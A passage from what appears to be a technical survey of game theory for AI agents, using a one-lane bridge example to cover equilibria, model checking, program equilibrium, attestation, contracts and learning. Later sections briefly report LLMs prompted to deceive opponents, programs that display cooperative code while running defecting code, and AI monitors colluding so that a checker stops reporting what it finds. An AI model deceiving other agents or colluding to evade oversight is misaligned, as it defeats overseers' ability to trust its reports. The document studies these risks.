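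The bridge game has other equilibria with higher payoffs, so it is not strictly unprofitable. But its mixed equilibrium has a further weakness as a prediction. Suppose the other vehicle is an armoured truck that loses only 1 in a collision, while the agent still loses 10. The truck is indifferent when the agent crosses with probability 4/5, so the agent crosses with that probability in the new mixed equilibrium. The truck still crosses with probability 2/7, because that probability depends only on the agent's payoffs, which haven't changed. The agent therefore crosses more often than before, even though it has more to lose than the truck. The mathematics is correct, but few people would expect vehicles to behave this way. The oddity arises because, as Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, a player randomises in equilibrium only to keep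 the others from deviating, and has no need to do so for its own sake.

### Several equilibria

The bridge game has two more equilibria, in which one car crosses and the other waits. The car that crosses gets 3 and the other gets 0, both better than −5/7. But each car prefers the equilibrium in which it crosses, and if both act on that preference, they collide and each gets −10.

Even if the agent knew everyone's payoffs perfectly, it would not know which equilibrium to expect. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests …*, see this as a reason to favour maximin. If a player has several maximin strategies, they all guarantee the same minimum payoff, whichever strategy the opponent uses. A maximin player also needs to know only its own payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in some games two maximin players each earn strictly more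 than in any equilibrium. This advantage can survive small changes to the payoffs, provided that both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. The advantage doesn't arise in the bridge example, because two maximin players earn −5/7 each.

Something outside the payoff table, such as a sign that gives priority to uphill traffic, can help the agents choose between equilibria. A traffic light would let them take turns, and both would obey it without police, since the agent with a green light expects the other to wait and the agent with a red light expects the other to cross. Aumann calls this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a suggestion and can't gain by ignoring it if the others follow theirs.

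A signal can do even better if each player sees only its own part. Aumann's example is a game of chicken between two drivers. If both yield, each gets 6; if only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7; if neither yields, both get 0. A referee picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver yields, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to yield knows the other is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding therefore earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5, so the driver obeys. A driver told to go knows the other will yield, and obeys because going earns 7 instead of 6. Each driver earns 5 on average, compared with 4.5 from tossing a coin between the two equilibria in which only one yields, or about 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium.

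Agents that have never met may have no shared signal or third party to help them settle on the same equilibrium. Agents that meet repeatedly might learn to play a particular one, but that depends on how they learn.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In 1982, *Management Science* published a dispute about whether an agent should rely on equilibrium at all. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should form personal probabilities for what the opponent will do, then maximise expected payoff. In a single encounter, the player's other beliefs about the opponent matter only if they affect those probabilities. At the bridge, the agent could estimate q by considering different types of driver, as in type-based reasoning. If q is above 5/7 and the agent has no cap on collisions, it should cross, and it doesn't need an equilibrium to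 decide this.

Their best argument is that the theory of rational choice covers how to act on probabilities about other people, but not what those probabilities should be. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* restates this by treating both the other players' rationality and their beliefs about the agent's rationality as empirical questions. The agent should use all available evidence on both questions.

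Harsanyi (1982) replied in the same issue, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that rejecting equilibrium and similar concepts throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

Ann's game supports this reply. Suppose she gives r a probability of 1/2, and l and c a probability of 1/4 each. These probabilities are consistent, and they make z her best choice, with an expected payoff of 2. Her mistake is to form these beliefs without considering Bob's payoffs, which give him no reason ever to play r. If he plays l or c, z gives her a payoff of 0.

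Kadane and Larkey's position is consistent with this example, because Bob's payoffs are evidence that Ann should use. The disagreement is about cases that elimination does not settle, such as the bridge. There, a rational driver who expects the agent to wait will cross, and one who expects it to cross will wait, so rationality alone allows every value of q from 0 to 1. To get 5/7, the agent must also assume that both cars are playing the same mixed equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey have the better case here. Aumann later admitted that the usual reasoning for equilibrium can sound like a "plain old circular argument", because each player plays its part only if it expects the other to do so.

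Aumann argued in 1987 that the Bayesian and game-theoretic views fit together. He proved that if all players start from a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what it knows, then the probabilities of their joint actions, as seen by an outside observer, form a correlated equilibrium. The theorem needs no external signal, such as a traffic light, because the players' private information can correlate their actions. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) derived correlated equilibrium without assuming a common prior, by requiring that the players' choices never let an outside bettor make a sure profit from them.

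Aumann's theorem limits how often the cars can collide on the bridge. Each car crosses only when, given what it knows, the other waits with probability at least 5/7. So for each car, the outcome in which it crosses alone must be at least 2.5 times as likely as a collision. Collisions can therefore occur in at most 1 of every 1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 6 encounters. That limit is far too high to be safe, but it holds for every correlated equilibrium, so the agent doesn't need to know which one applies.

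The bound depends on the common prior. Aumann defends this assumption by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Without a common prior, rationality rules out very little. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which, under perfect play, one player wins 1 and the other loses 1. If the players start from different priors, both can expect to win 3, and neither ever has to choose its optimal action. Two cars from different companies may be in this position if their designers trained them on different data.

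### Checking what a group can enforce

An engineer who has a model of all the agents can use a model checker to find out what some of them can bring about. The checker takes a description of the system and a property written in logic, and determines whether the property holds. Unlike a test, it covers all the behaviour the model allows.

For systems of several agents, the property often uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Its central operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, means that the agents in group C have strategies that make something happen whatever the others do. Probabilistic ATL adds a required probability. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with two companies that share a river. In every period, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated, and the water quality is low, normal or high. For company A, one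 can write

⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≥0.5) X high.

X means "in the next period". In words, company A has a strategy that makes the water quality high in the next period with probability at least 0.5, whatever the other company does.

Suppose the quality is normal now. If both companies treat their water, it will become high, and if both discharge, it will become low. If only one treats, it will become high or low with probability 0.5 each. Company A can therefore ensure a probability of at least 0.5 that the quality becomes high by treating its water, so the formula is true.

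For a goal further ahead, the checker works backwards from the last period. With one period left, company A can ensure high quality with probability 0.75 if the quality is high, 0.5 if it is normal and 0 if it is low. With two periods left and normal quality, A treats, and in the worst case the other company discharges. The quality then becomes high or low with equal probability, so A can ensure only 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375.

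When the agents act at the same time, each step of this calculation is a small zero-sum game between the group and everyone else, which the checker can solve with von Neumann's theorem. If the goal has no deadline, the checker repeats the calculation until the values converge. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, does this for games with random events.

The result is a security level for an event instead of a payoff, and it does not depend on the others' goals. At the bridge, the agent can rule out a collision by never crossing, but it can't guarantee a 99% chance of reaching the other side without one, because the model allows the other car to cross at the same moment every time.

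In rational verification, the engineer gives each agent a goal, and the checker examines the equilibria of the resulting game. It can test whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium, which shows that self-interested agents could settle on it, or in all of them. At the bridge, "no collision" holds in both equilibria where one car crosses and the other waits, but not in the mixed equilibrium, where each car chooses at random. A checker that considers only deterministic strategies will correctly report that "no collision" holds in every equilibrium it considers, but the cars could still crash if each followed a different one. A property that holds in all equilibria is therefore guaranteed only if the agents play the same equilibrium.

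### Uncertain probabilities and limited memory

Engineers usually estimate a model's probabilities from data, so the estimates can be slightly wrong. Berthon and colleagues ask whether a group can still ensure its goal for every set of probabilities within a given margin. If each probability in the river example may be off by 0.05, company A's treatment may produce high quality with probability only 0.45, and the formula above is no longer guaranteed to hold. Together, the two companies can still ensure high quality in the next period with probability at least 0.95.

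The guarantee also depends on whether the errors are linked. If they are independent, company A's worst case over two periods falls from 0.375 to 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315. If instead the chance of improving from normal to high is 0.5 + x and the chance of staying high is 0.75 − x, where x is anywhere from 0 to 0.25, the product never falls below 0.375, because the error that lowers the second chance raises the first. An engineer who knows of this link can guarantee 0.375 rather than 0.315, even though these errors are up to five times larger.

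The agents' memory causes a bigger difficulty. An agent often sees only part of the situation, so its best action may depend on everything it has observed. If its strategy may use an unlimited history, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and formula. For ordinary ATL, this holds even without randomness in the system.

Limiting a strategy's memory solves this problem. Berthon and colleagues represent a strategy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Only finitely many deterministic machines of a given size exist, so a program could in principle try them all. After fixing the group's strategy, the program only has to find the worst outcome that the other agents and the uncertain probabilities can produce. For simple properties with independent errors, existing methods do this quickly.

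A small memory can be useful if the agent uses it well. An agent with two internal states can remember forever whether another car has ever cut in front of it, while an agent that stores only its last 100 observations will forget this after 100 uneventful ones. Berthon and colleagues prove that finite-state machines like the first agent can do everything that strategies based on a fixed number of recent observations can do, and more.

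The search can still take a very long time. For formulas with a single layer of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ operators, the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but may need a long time to find one. Nested operators or an unlimited number of linked errors can make the problem even harder. Berthon and colleagues present theoretical results and consider it too early to implement related techniques for multi-agent systems.

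The memory limit applies only to the group named in the formula, while the others may use any strategy. This is cautious when the group is the agent's own side, but less so when it is an attacker. In one of Berthon and colleagues' examples, the formula states that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2. If the formula holds with bounded memory, it rules out such a strategy only for attackers within the memory limit, and an attacker that remembers more might still have one.

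## Making the others inspectable or bound by commitments

In all the methods so far, the agent takes the other agent as given and tries to predict what it will do. The agent can also try to change the situation so that it has less to predict. Suppose the oncoming car at the bridge transmits its program, which makes it wait whenever another car got there first. If the agent arrived first and can be sure that this program controls the oncoming car, it can cross without estimating q.

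Better predictions are also no help when the predicted outcome is itself the problem. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The players might be two programmers deciding whether to open their spare disk space to each other. These are the payoffs to one player, and the other's are the mirror image:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
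|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **The player defects** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect and get 0. Each predicts the other correctly, but both would have preferred to cooperate and get 2 each.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the others' text before it returns an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own program. Unlike in the ordinary game, a player who switches to defecting can affect the other players' actions, because their programs read the changed text.

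Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the deviator gets at most 0. (The program needs access to its own text, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that a programmer can also write a program that reproduces its own text.)

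The same construction works for other games and more players. If all the texts match, the programs carry out an agreed set of strategies. If one player's text differs, the rest hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that some set of strategies would give, as long as nobody gets less than this lowest payoff. At the bridge, that payoff is −5/7. A shared program could let the car from the north cross first when the texts match. When they differ, the program could make its own car cross with probability 2/7, which holds the other car to −5/7 whatever it does.

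This would settle which equilibrium to expect at the bridge only if the car makers had already agreed on the text. A single renamed variable would make the two programs treat each other as deviators. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to decide in advance which texts to include.

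### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on the other program's behaviour rather than the wording of its source code. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

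When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs. If a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself.

The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself. L is the statement "if L is provable, then P is true".

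1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. This is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and P follows from step 2.

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, because it depends only on what the programs do.

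FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this because, before it cooperates, it also requires a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

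The larger weakness is that someone has to find the proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible.

### A trusting program that defects against itself

A real program can't search forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and compares two programs. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot with this limit. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect.

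The limit on proof length, k, matters even against the simplest opponent, a program that always defects. CUPOD cooperates with this program when k = 10, because no proof that it always defects fits into ten characters, but finds a proof and defects when k is a billion.

For large enough k, two DUPOCs cooperate, for the same reason that two FairBots do, and two CUPODs defect. A CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both will. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect, particularly for the CUPODs, since neither gives the other any reason for suspicion.

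Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and vice versa. The proof system treats the two words alike, so swapping them in both programs must also swap them in the outcome. The swap produces the same match with the players' places exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

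Duclaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check this result and the outcomes for a library of eight small programs. Of the 36 possible pairings, two remain undecided because they depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search has failed. An agent can therefore have the complete source code of both players, each only a few lines long, and still not know what will happen.

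### Simulating the other program

A program can also run the other program and see what it does. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

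With ε = 0.05, two such programs run 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright. Each program up the chain then copies that action, so both players cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 only when the other program cooperates outright, so they average 0.15 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

The table compares the average payoffs of the three designs in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming large enough search limits and ε = 0.05:

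| Opponent | Matching text | Searching for a proof | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same design, written differently | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Simulation doesn't require understanding the other program, so it can work on a neural network. Its main weakness appears with three or more players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the expected number grows exponentially. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this growth but can leave the program unable to tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected in the simulation only after seeing player 3 defect in a simulation of its own.

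Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation to run. This makes nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem possible. They also prove that programs based on simulation can't achieve all of these payoffs without shared random numbers.

### What no checker can decide

An agent that meets many different programs cannot have a general checker that takes any program and correctly reports whether it will cooperate. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

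If such a checker existed, it could also determine whether any given program M eventually stops. A new program that first runs M and then cooperates will cooperate exactly when M stops, so checking whether the new program cooperates would show whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Proofs about particular programs or restricted kinds of program are still possible under the theorem. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always stop. An agent can also impose a time limit or work with a finite model, as in model checking. A checker for all programs can still be useful if it is allowed to return "don't know", which is how DUPOC treats a failed search. However, it will reject some programs that would have cooperated.

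Cooper and colleagues make this trade-off in their own design. They need to know whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers, which is undecidable, so they check whether the program reads those numbers at all. A program that reads them fails the check even if its output doesn't depend on them.

### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, people had to write and analyse the programs in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do both. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the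 code with a random string. The models did worse on strategies that choose at random.

Random guessing would score 50%, so these models understood much of what they read. But a 12% error rate is far too high for an agent with a 1% cap, and the question was easy to answer by running each program for ten rounds, which is how the researchers got the correct answers. Reading code would be most valuable when there are too many situations to run, which the test did not cover. Newer models would probably score higher.

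Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies saw the code their opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote a program that played ten rounds. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

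The deceptive copies tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not earn much more than them. All three kinds earned the most against the cooperative copies, which lost something, but not much, to the other two kinds. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful kinds spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive kind could become established. So readable code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

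Most agents will know something about each other without seeing each other's full code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching between 60% and 80%. The score was only a number in the prompt, so someone who wanted these models to cooperate could have reported a high one.

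Duclaux and colleagues studied partial knowledge with their eight small programs. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with was at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, no equilibrium was fully cooperative when the information removed 47% or less of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Removing 14% was enough with a threshold of 0.5, while a threshold of 1 required complete information. The exact figures depend on these eight programs and on how the researchers measured similarity between them, but higher thresholds required more information in both versions they tried.

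### Checking which program is running

All of this assumes that the program an agent reads is the one that will act. If a player can show a cooperative program but run one that defects, undetected, it gains by defecting, just as in the ordinary game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such swaps, the only outcomes of program equilibria (without randomising over programs) are the equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

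Testing the other program helps only partly, because a program can behave well on the inputs testers use and differently on others. Engineers have three more tools, each supporting a different claim about the other agent.

If the agent can identify the other car, it knows which records apply to it. The other car signs its messages with a secret digital key, and an authority confirms which company holds that key. This doesn't prove anything about how the car will behave. But if one maker's cars wait less reliably than the rest, an agent with a 1% cap could wait for those cars and still cross in front of the others. Without identities, it would have to treat every car alike. An injured party also knows whom to sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

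A certificate records what someone found when they examined a particular version of the software. Suppose a certifier puts the software through 299 independent encounters, drawn at random from the kind that occur at the bridge, and the car waits in all of them. If its true chance of waiting were below 99%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The certificate therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that this version waits at least 99% of the time in such encounters. It doesn't cover the next version, or encounters with a driver who has learned how to make the car go without waiting.

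Attestation lets an agent check that the car on the road loaded the certified software. A protected chip in the car computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The agent sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so the car can't replay an old answer. If the fingerprint matches the certified version's, the agent can conclude that the car loaded that version, provided it trusts the chip's maker. The agent must also know that this software controls the brakes and that no second computer can override it. The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects behaviour, which for an agent built on a language model includes the learned weights and standing instructions as well as the program that runs them. Even then, instructions that arrive after loading could change that agent's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

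Attestation can show which weights a system loaded, but not how the system will behave. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical, and that different weights can represent the same behaviour. They therefore have language models write policies as ordinary code and revise each agent's code in response to the others'. Other agents can then read the policy, but this gives them a guarantee only if the code alone chooses the actions. If the model can overrule the code, the other agents must still predict what a neural network will do.

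### Contracts

A contract leaves the other agent free to act as it likes but changes the payoffs of its actions. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, includes contracts that set payments between players for particular actions.

Suppose that before the prisoner's dilemma both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating now earns −1 + 2 = 1, while defecting earns 0 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, as it would be with any payment above 1. This supports the prediction that a player who cares only about these payoffs will cooperate, whatever it believes about the other.

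With a payment of 3, a player who cooperates gets 2 whether the other cooperates or defects (−1 + 3 = 2 in the second case). The contract raises the player's security level from 0 to 2, so the player no longer needs to assume that the other is rational. The player still has to assume that the payment will arrive, which requires someone who can observe the defection and make the defector pay, for example from deposits both players made beforehand.

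Both players have reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 0 without it, but neither would want to be bound alone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each side is bound only if the other is.

Contracts are better at protecting an agent's payoff than at preventing a bad event. At the bridge, a payment of 13 after a collision would bring the payoff of a car with right of way from −10 back to 3, but the collision would still have happened. A passenger who wants the chance of a collision capped at 1% benefits only if the threat of having to pay makes the other car wait.

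### When being readable is a disadvantage

An agent that publishes its program also makes itself easier to exploit. At the bridge, an agent that plays its maximin strategy can safely reveal the probability that it will cross, but not the result of the random draw. The code may also contain private information, such as how much a passenger would pay to arrive on time. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* addresses this privacy problem with programs that reveal private information only under certain conditions, which can depend on the other player's program.

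A visible commitment can also be a threat. Suppose the oncoming car proves that its program always crosses. The agent's best response is to wait, so it gets 0 and the other car gets 3. The agent could try to deter this by committing first to cross with probability 2/7 against any such car, which would then get −5/7 on average. But if the other car crossed anyway, the agent would lose an average of 20/7 by carrying out the threat, and nothing by waiting.

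If both cars commit to crossing before they have read each other's programs, they collide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls this kind of contest a commitment race and gives the example of two drivers in a game of chicken who each throw out the steering wheel. Transparency can make such races worse, since a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can't see it. It can also help, because a country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. Clifton leaves open when each effect is stronger. For the bridge, one answer is a rule that sets priority before either car arrives, with a penalty for programs that ignore it.

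Even when transparency produces cooperation, the cooperation may harm others. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. These promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, so the sellers cooperate and their customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues worry about similarly harmful cooperation among AI systems. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work or argue against it, and if the two can read each other well enough to cooperate, the checker may stop reporting what it finds.

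## Whether strategic learners can be predicted at all

Suppose both cars at the bridge learn. Each forecasts the other's behaviour from their past encounters, then chooses its best action given that forecast. To predict the other car, each must therefore work out what the other expects it to do. Bayesian prediction over types still works here, but only if the agent's list of types includes the other car's way of learning. Game theorists have argued for three decades about whether the list can include it.

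### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat the same game indefinitely, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy that maximises its expected payoff under those beliefs. Later payoffs count for less. The players need not know each other's payoffs or think each other rational.

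The theorem's one demanding condition, the grain of truth, is that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do. If this holds, then with probability 1 the players' forecasts eventually become as accurate as one likes and stay so. Play also comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small ε by changing policy.

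The first half of the proof shows that bad forecasts must become rare. If the agent's prior gives the other agent's true policy a weight of w, then the probability it assigned in advance to any sequence of actions is at least w times the true probability. On average, each bad forecast lowers the ratio of the assigned probability to the true one, but that ratio can't fall below w.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the total error over all time is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1/w. If a forecast's error is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability, the total is at most ln(1/w), which is 6.9 for w = 1/1,000. A forecast of whether the other car will wait that is off by ten percentage points has an error of at least 0.02. The agent should therefore expect to make at most about 345 forecasts that bad, however long it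 plays.

A best reply to a nearly correct forecast of the other players' behaviour is nearly a best reply to their actual behaviour. When this holds for every player, they are close to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium. At the bridge, the cars might take turns, or one might always give way.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a case where the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other follows a policy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", where t may be infinite. A patient player who is nearly sure that the other will defect in round 10 does best to defect from round 9, which is the policy with t = 9. Whatever the players' priors over t, their best replies also have this form, so each has a grain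 of truth about the other. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

But the list is tiny, and adding tit for tat makes the argument fail because the best replies are then no longer all on the list.

### Two learners who underestimate each other

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) shows the difficulty with a more natural set of beliefs. Each player thinks the other chooses at random with a fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value of that probability possible.

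Put two such cars at the bridge, with the same payoffs and all waiting probabilities equally likely at first. After the other car has waited k times in n encounters, each forecasts another wait with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), and it crosses if that is above 5/7, or 0.714. (At exactly 5/7, let it wait.)

| Encounter | Forecast that the other waits | What both cars do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Wait |
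| 2 | 0.67 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.75 | Cross and collide |
| 4 | 0.60 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.67 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.714 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.75 | Cross and collide |

The cars always have the same forecast, so they always do the same thing. In the long run, each waits in 5/7 of encounters, exactly as in the mixed equilibrium. Each estimates its risk when crossing at just under 2/7, but the true risk is 100% because the other car crosses too. Their average payoff is −25/7, five times as bad as the security level of −5/7.

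Each car would have learned to predict the other if the other had chosen at random with a fixed probability. Neither car chooses this way, because each reacts to what it has learned. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each player were certain it was the more sophisticated of the two.

Adding the other car's actual policy to the list does not solve the problem, because each addition leaves the other car's list incomplete, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. Once car A's list includes car B's policy, A's beliefs change, and so does its best reply. B's list now lacks A's new policy. If B adds it, B's best reply changes to a policy that A's list lacks. The agents need a set of policies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set like this is the grain of truth problem.

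### Nachbar's four conditions

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that for many games no reasonably even-handed set of policies will do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate this result and a later extension as four conditions that no set of policies can meet together:

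1. Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other.
2. Caution and symmetry: the set stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
3. Purity: for every policy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
4. Consistency: each agent always has a best reply, or nearly one, in the set.

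The result covers infinitely repeated games in which no action is weakly dominant and no single action guarantees the player a payoff as high as the lowest one the opponent can force on it. The bridge game qualifies because waiting guarantees the agent only −1, while the other car can't force its payoff below −5/7.

The bridge example also illustrates the proof. If the agent follows any deterministic policy and the other car runs an exact copy of it, the two always act alike, so the agent gets −10 or −1 in every encounter. If the agent could predict this, it would see that its policy was a mistake, because it could average −5/7 by playing its maximin strategy. So if the policy is a best reply to the agent's beliefs, an agent with those beliefs cannot learn to predict a copy of itself. But an even-handed set that contains the policy for one car also contains it for the other, and by learnability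 the agent must be able to learn to predict it. Nachbar calls the opponent in this argument the policy's evil twin. In matching pennies, the twin always plays the winning reply.

Randomising doesn't help if purity holds. It is optimal only between actions that the player expects to be equally good, so a deterministic policy that always picks one of them is optimal too. By purity, some such policy is in the set, and the argument about its twin applies.

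The two learners in the table fail on consistency because their best replies are not on their lists. The players in Leike and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma give up caution by leaving out tit for tat. Nachbar points out in a 1996 draft of his paper that if agents consider only policies below some limit on complexity, such as those that remember at most ten rounds, their best replies will in general exceed that limit. Settling for almost optimal replies does not avoid the problem, because the 2003 version of the theorem covers those too.

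Learnability can only be a modest requirement, because no agent can learn to predict every possible opponent. For any forecasting method, some opponent always takes whichever of two actions the method gives the lower probability, so the forecast probability is always off by at least a half.

Nachbar rules out a theory in which cautious beliefs are enough to guarantee accurate prediction. Players may still come to predict each other by luck, or because their beliefs agreed before they met. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also questions whether learnability has to cover every policy in the set. Players need to be able to learn only optimal play, and this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games.

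### Matching pennies with private payoffs

Foster and Young's result is more pessimistic, because prediction fails with certainty whatever one assumes about the players' beliefs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) starts from matching pennies, a game in which Ann and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they don't. The prizes are snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes them.

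Suppose Bob has been alternating and seems due to play tails. If Ann predicts tails, she plays tails. But if Bob predicts Ann well, he foresees this and plays heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Ann and Bob can't both make definite predictions that are correct, so at least one of them must intend to randomise.

For a rational player, that requires an exact tie between the two actions. If Bob expects Ann to play heads with probability 0.127, the values he places on the four outcomes must make his two actions equally good at exactly that probability. His forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the rounds so far, so only finitely many forecasts are possible in any given round. The values he places on the outcomes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero in every round.

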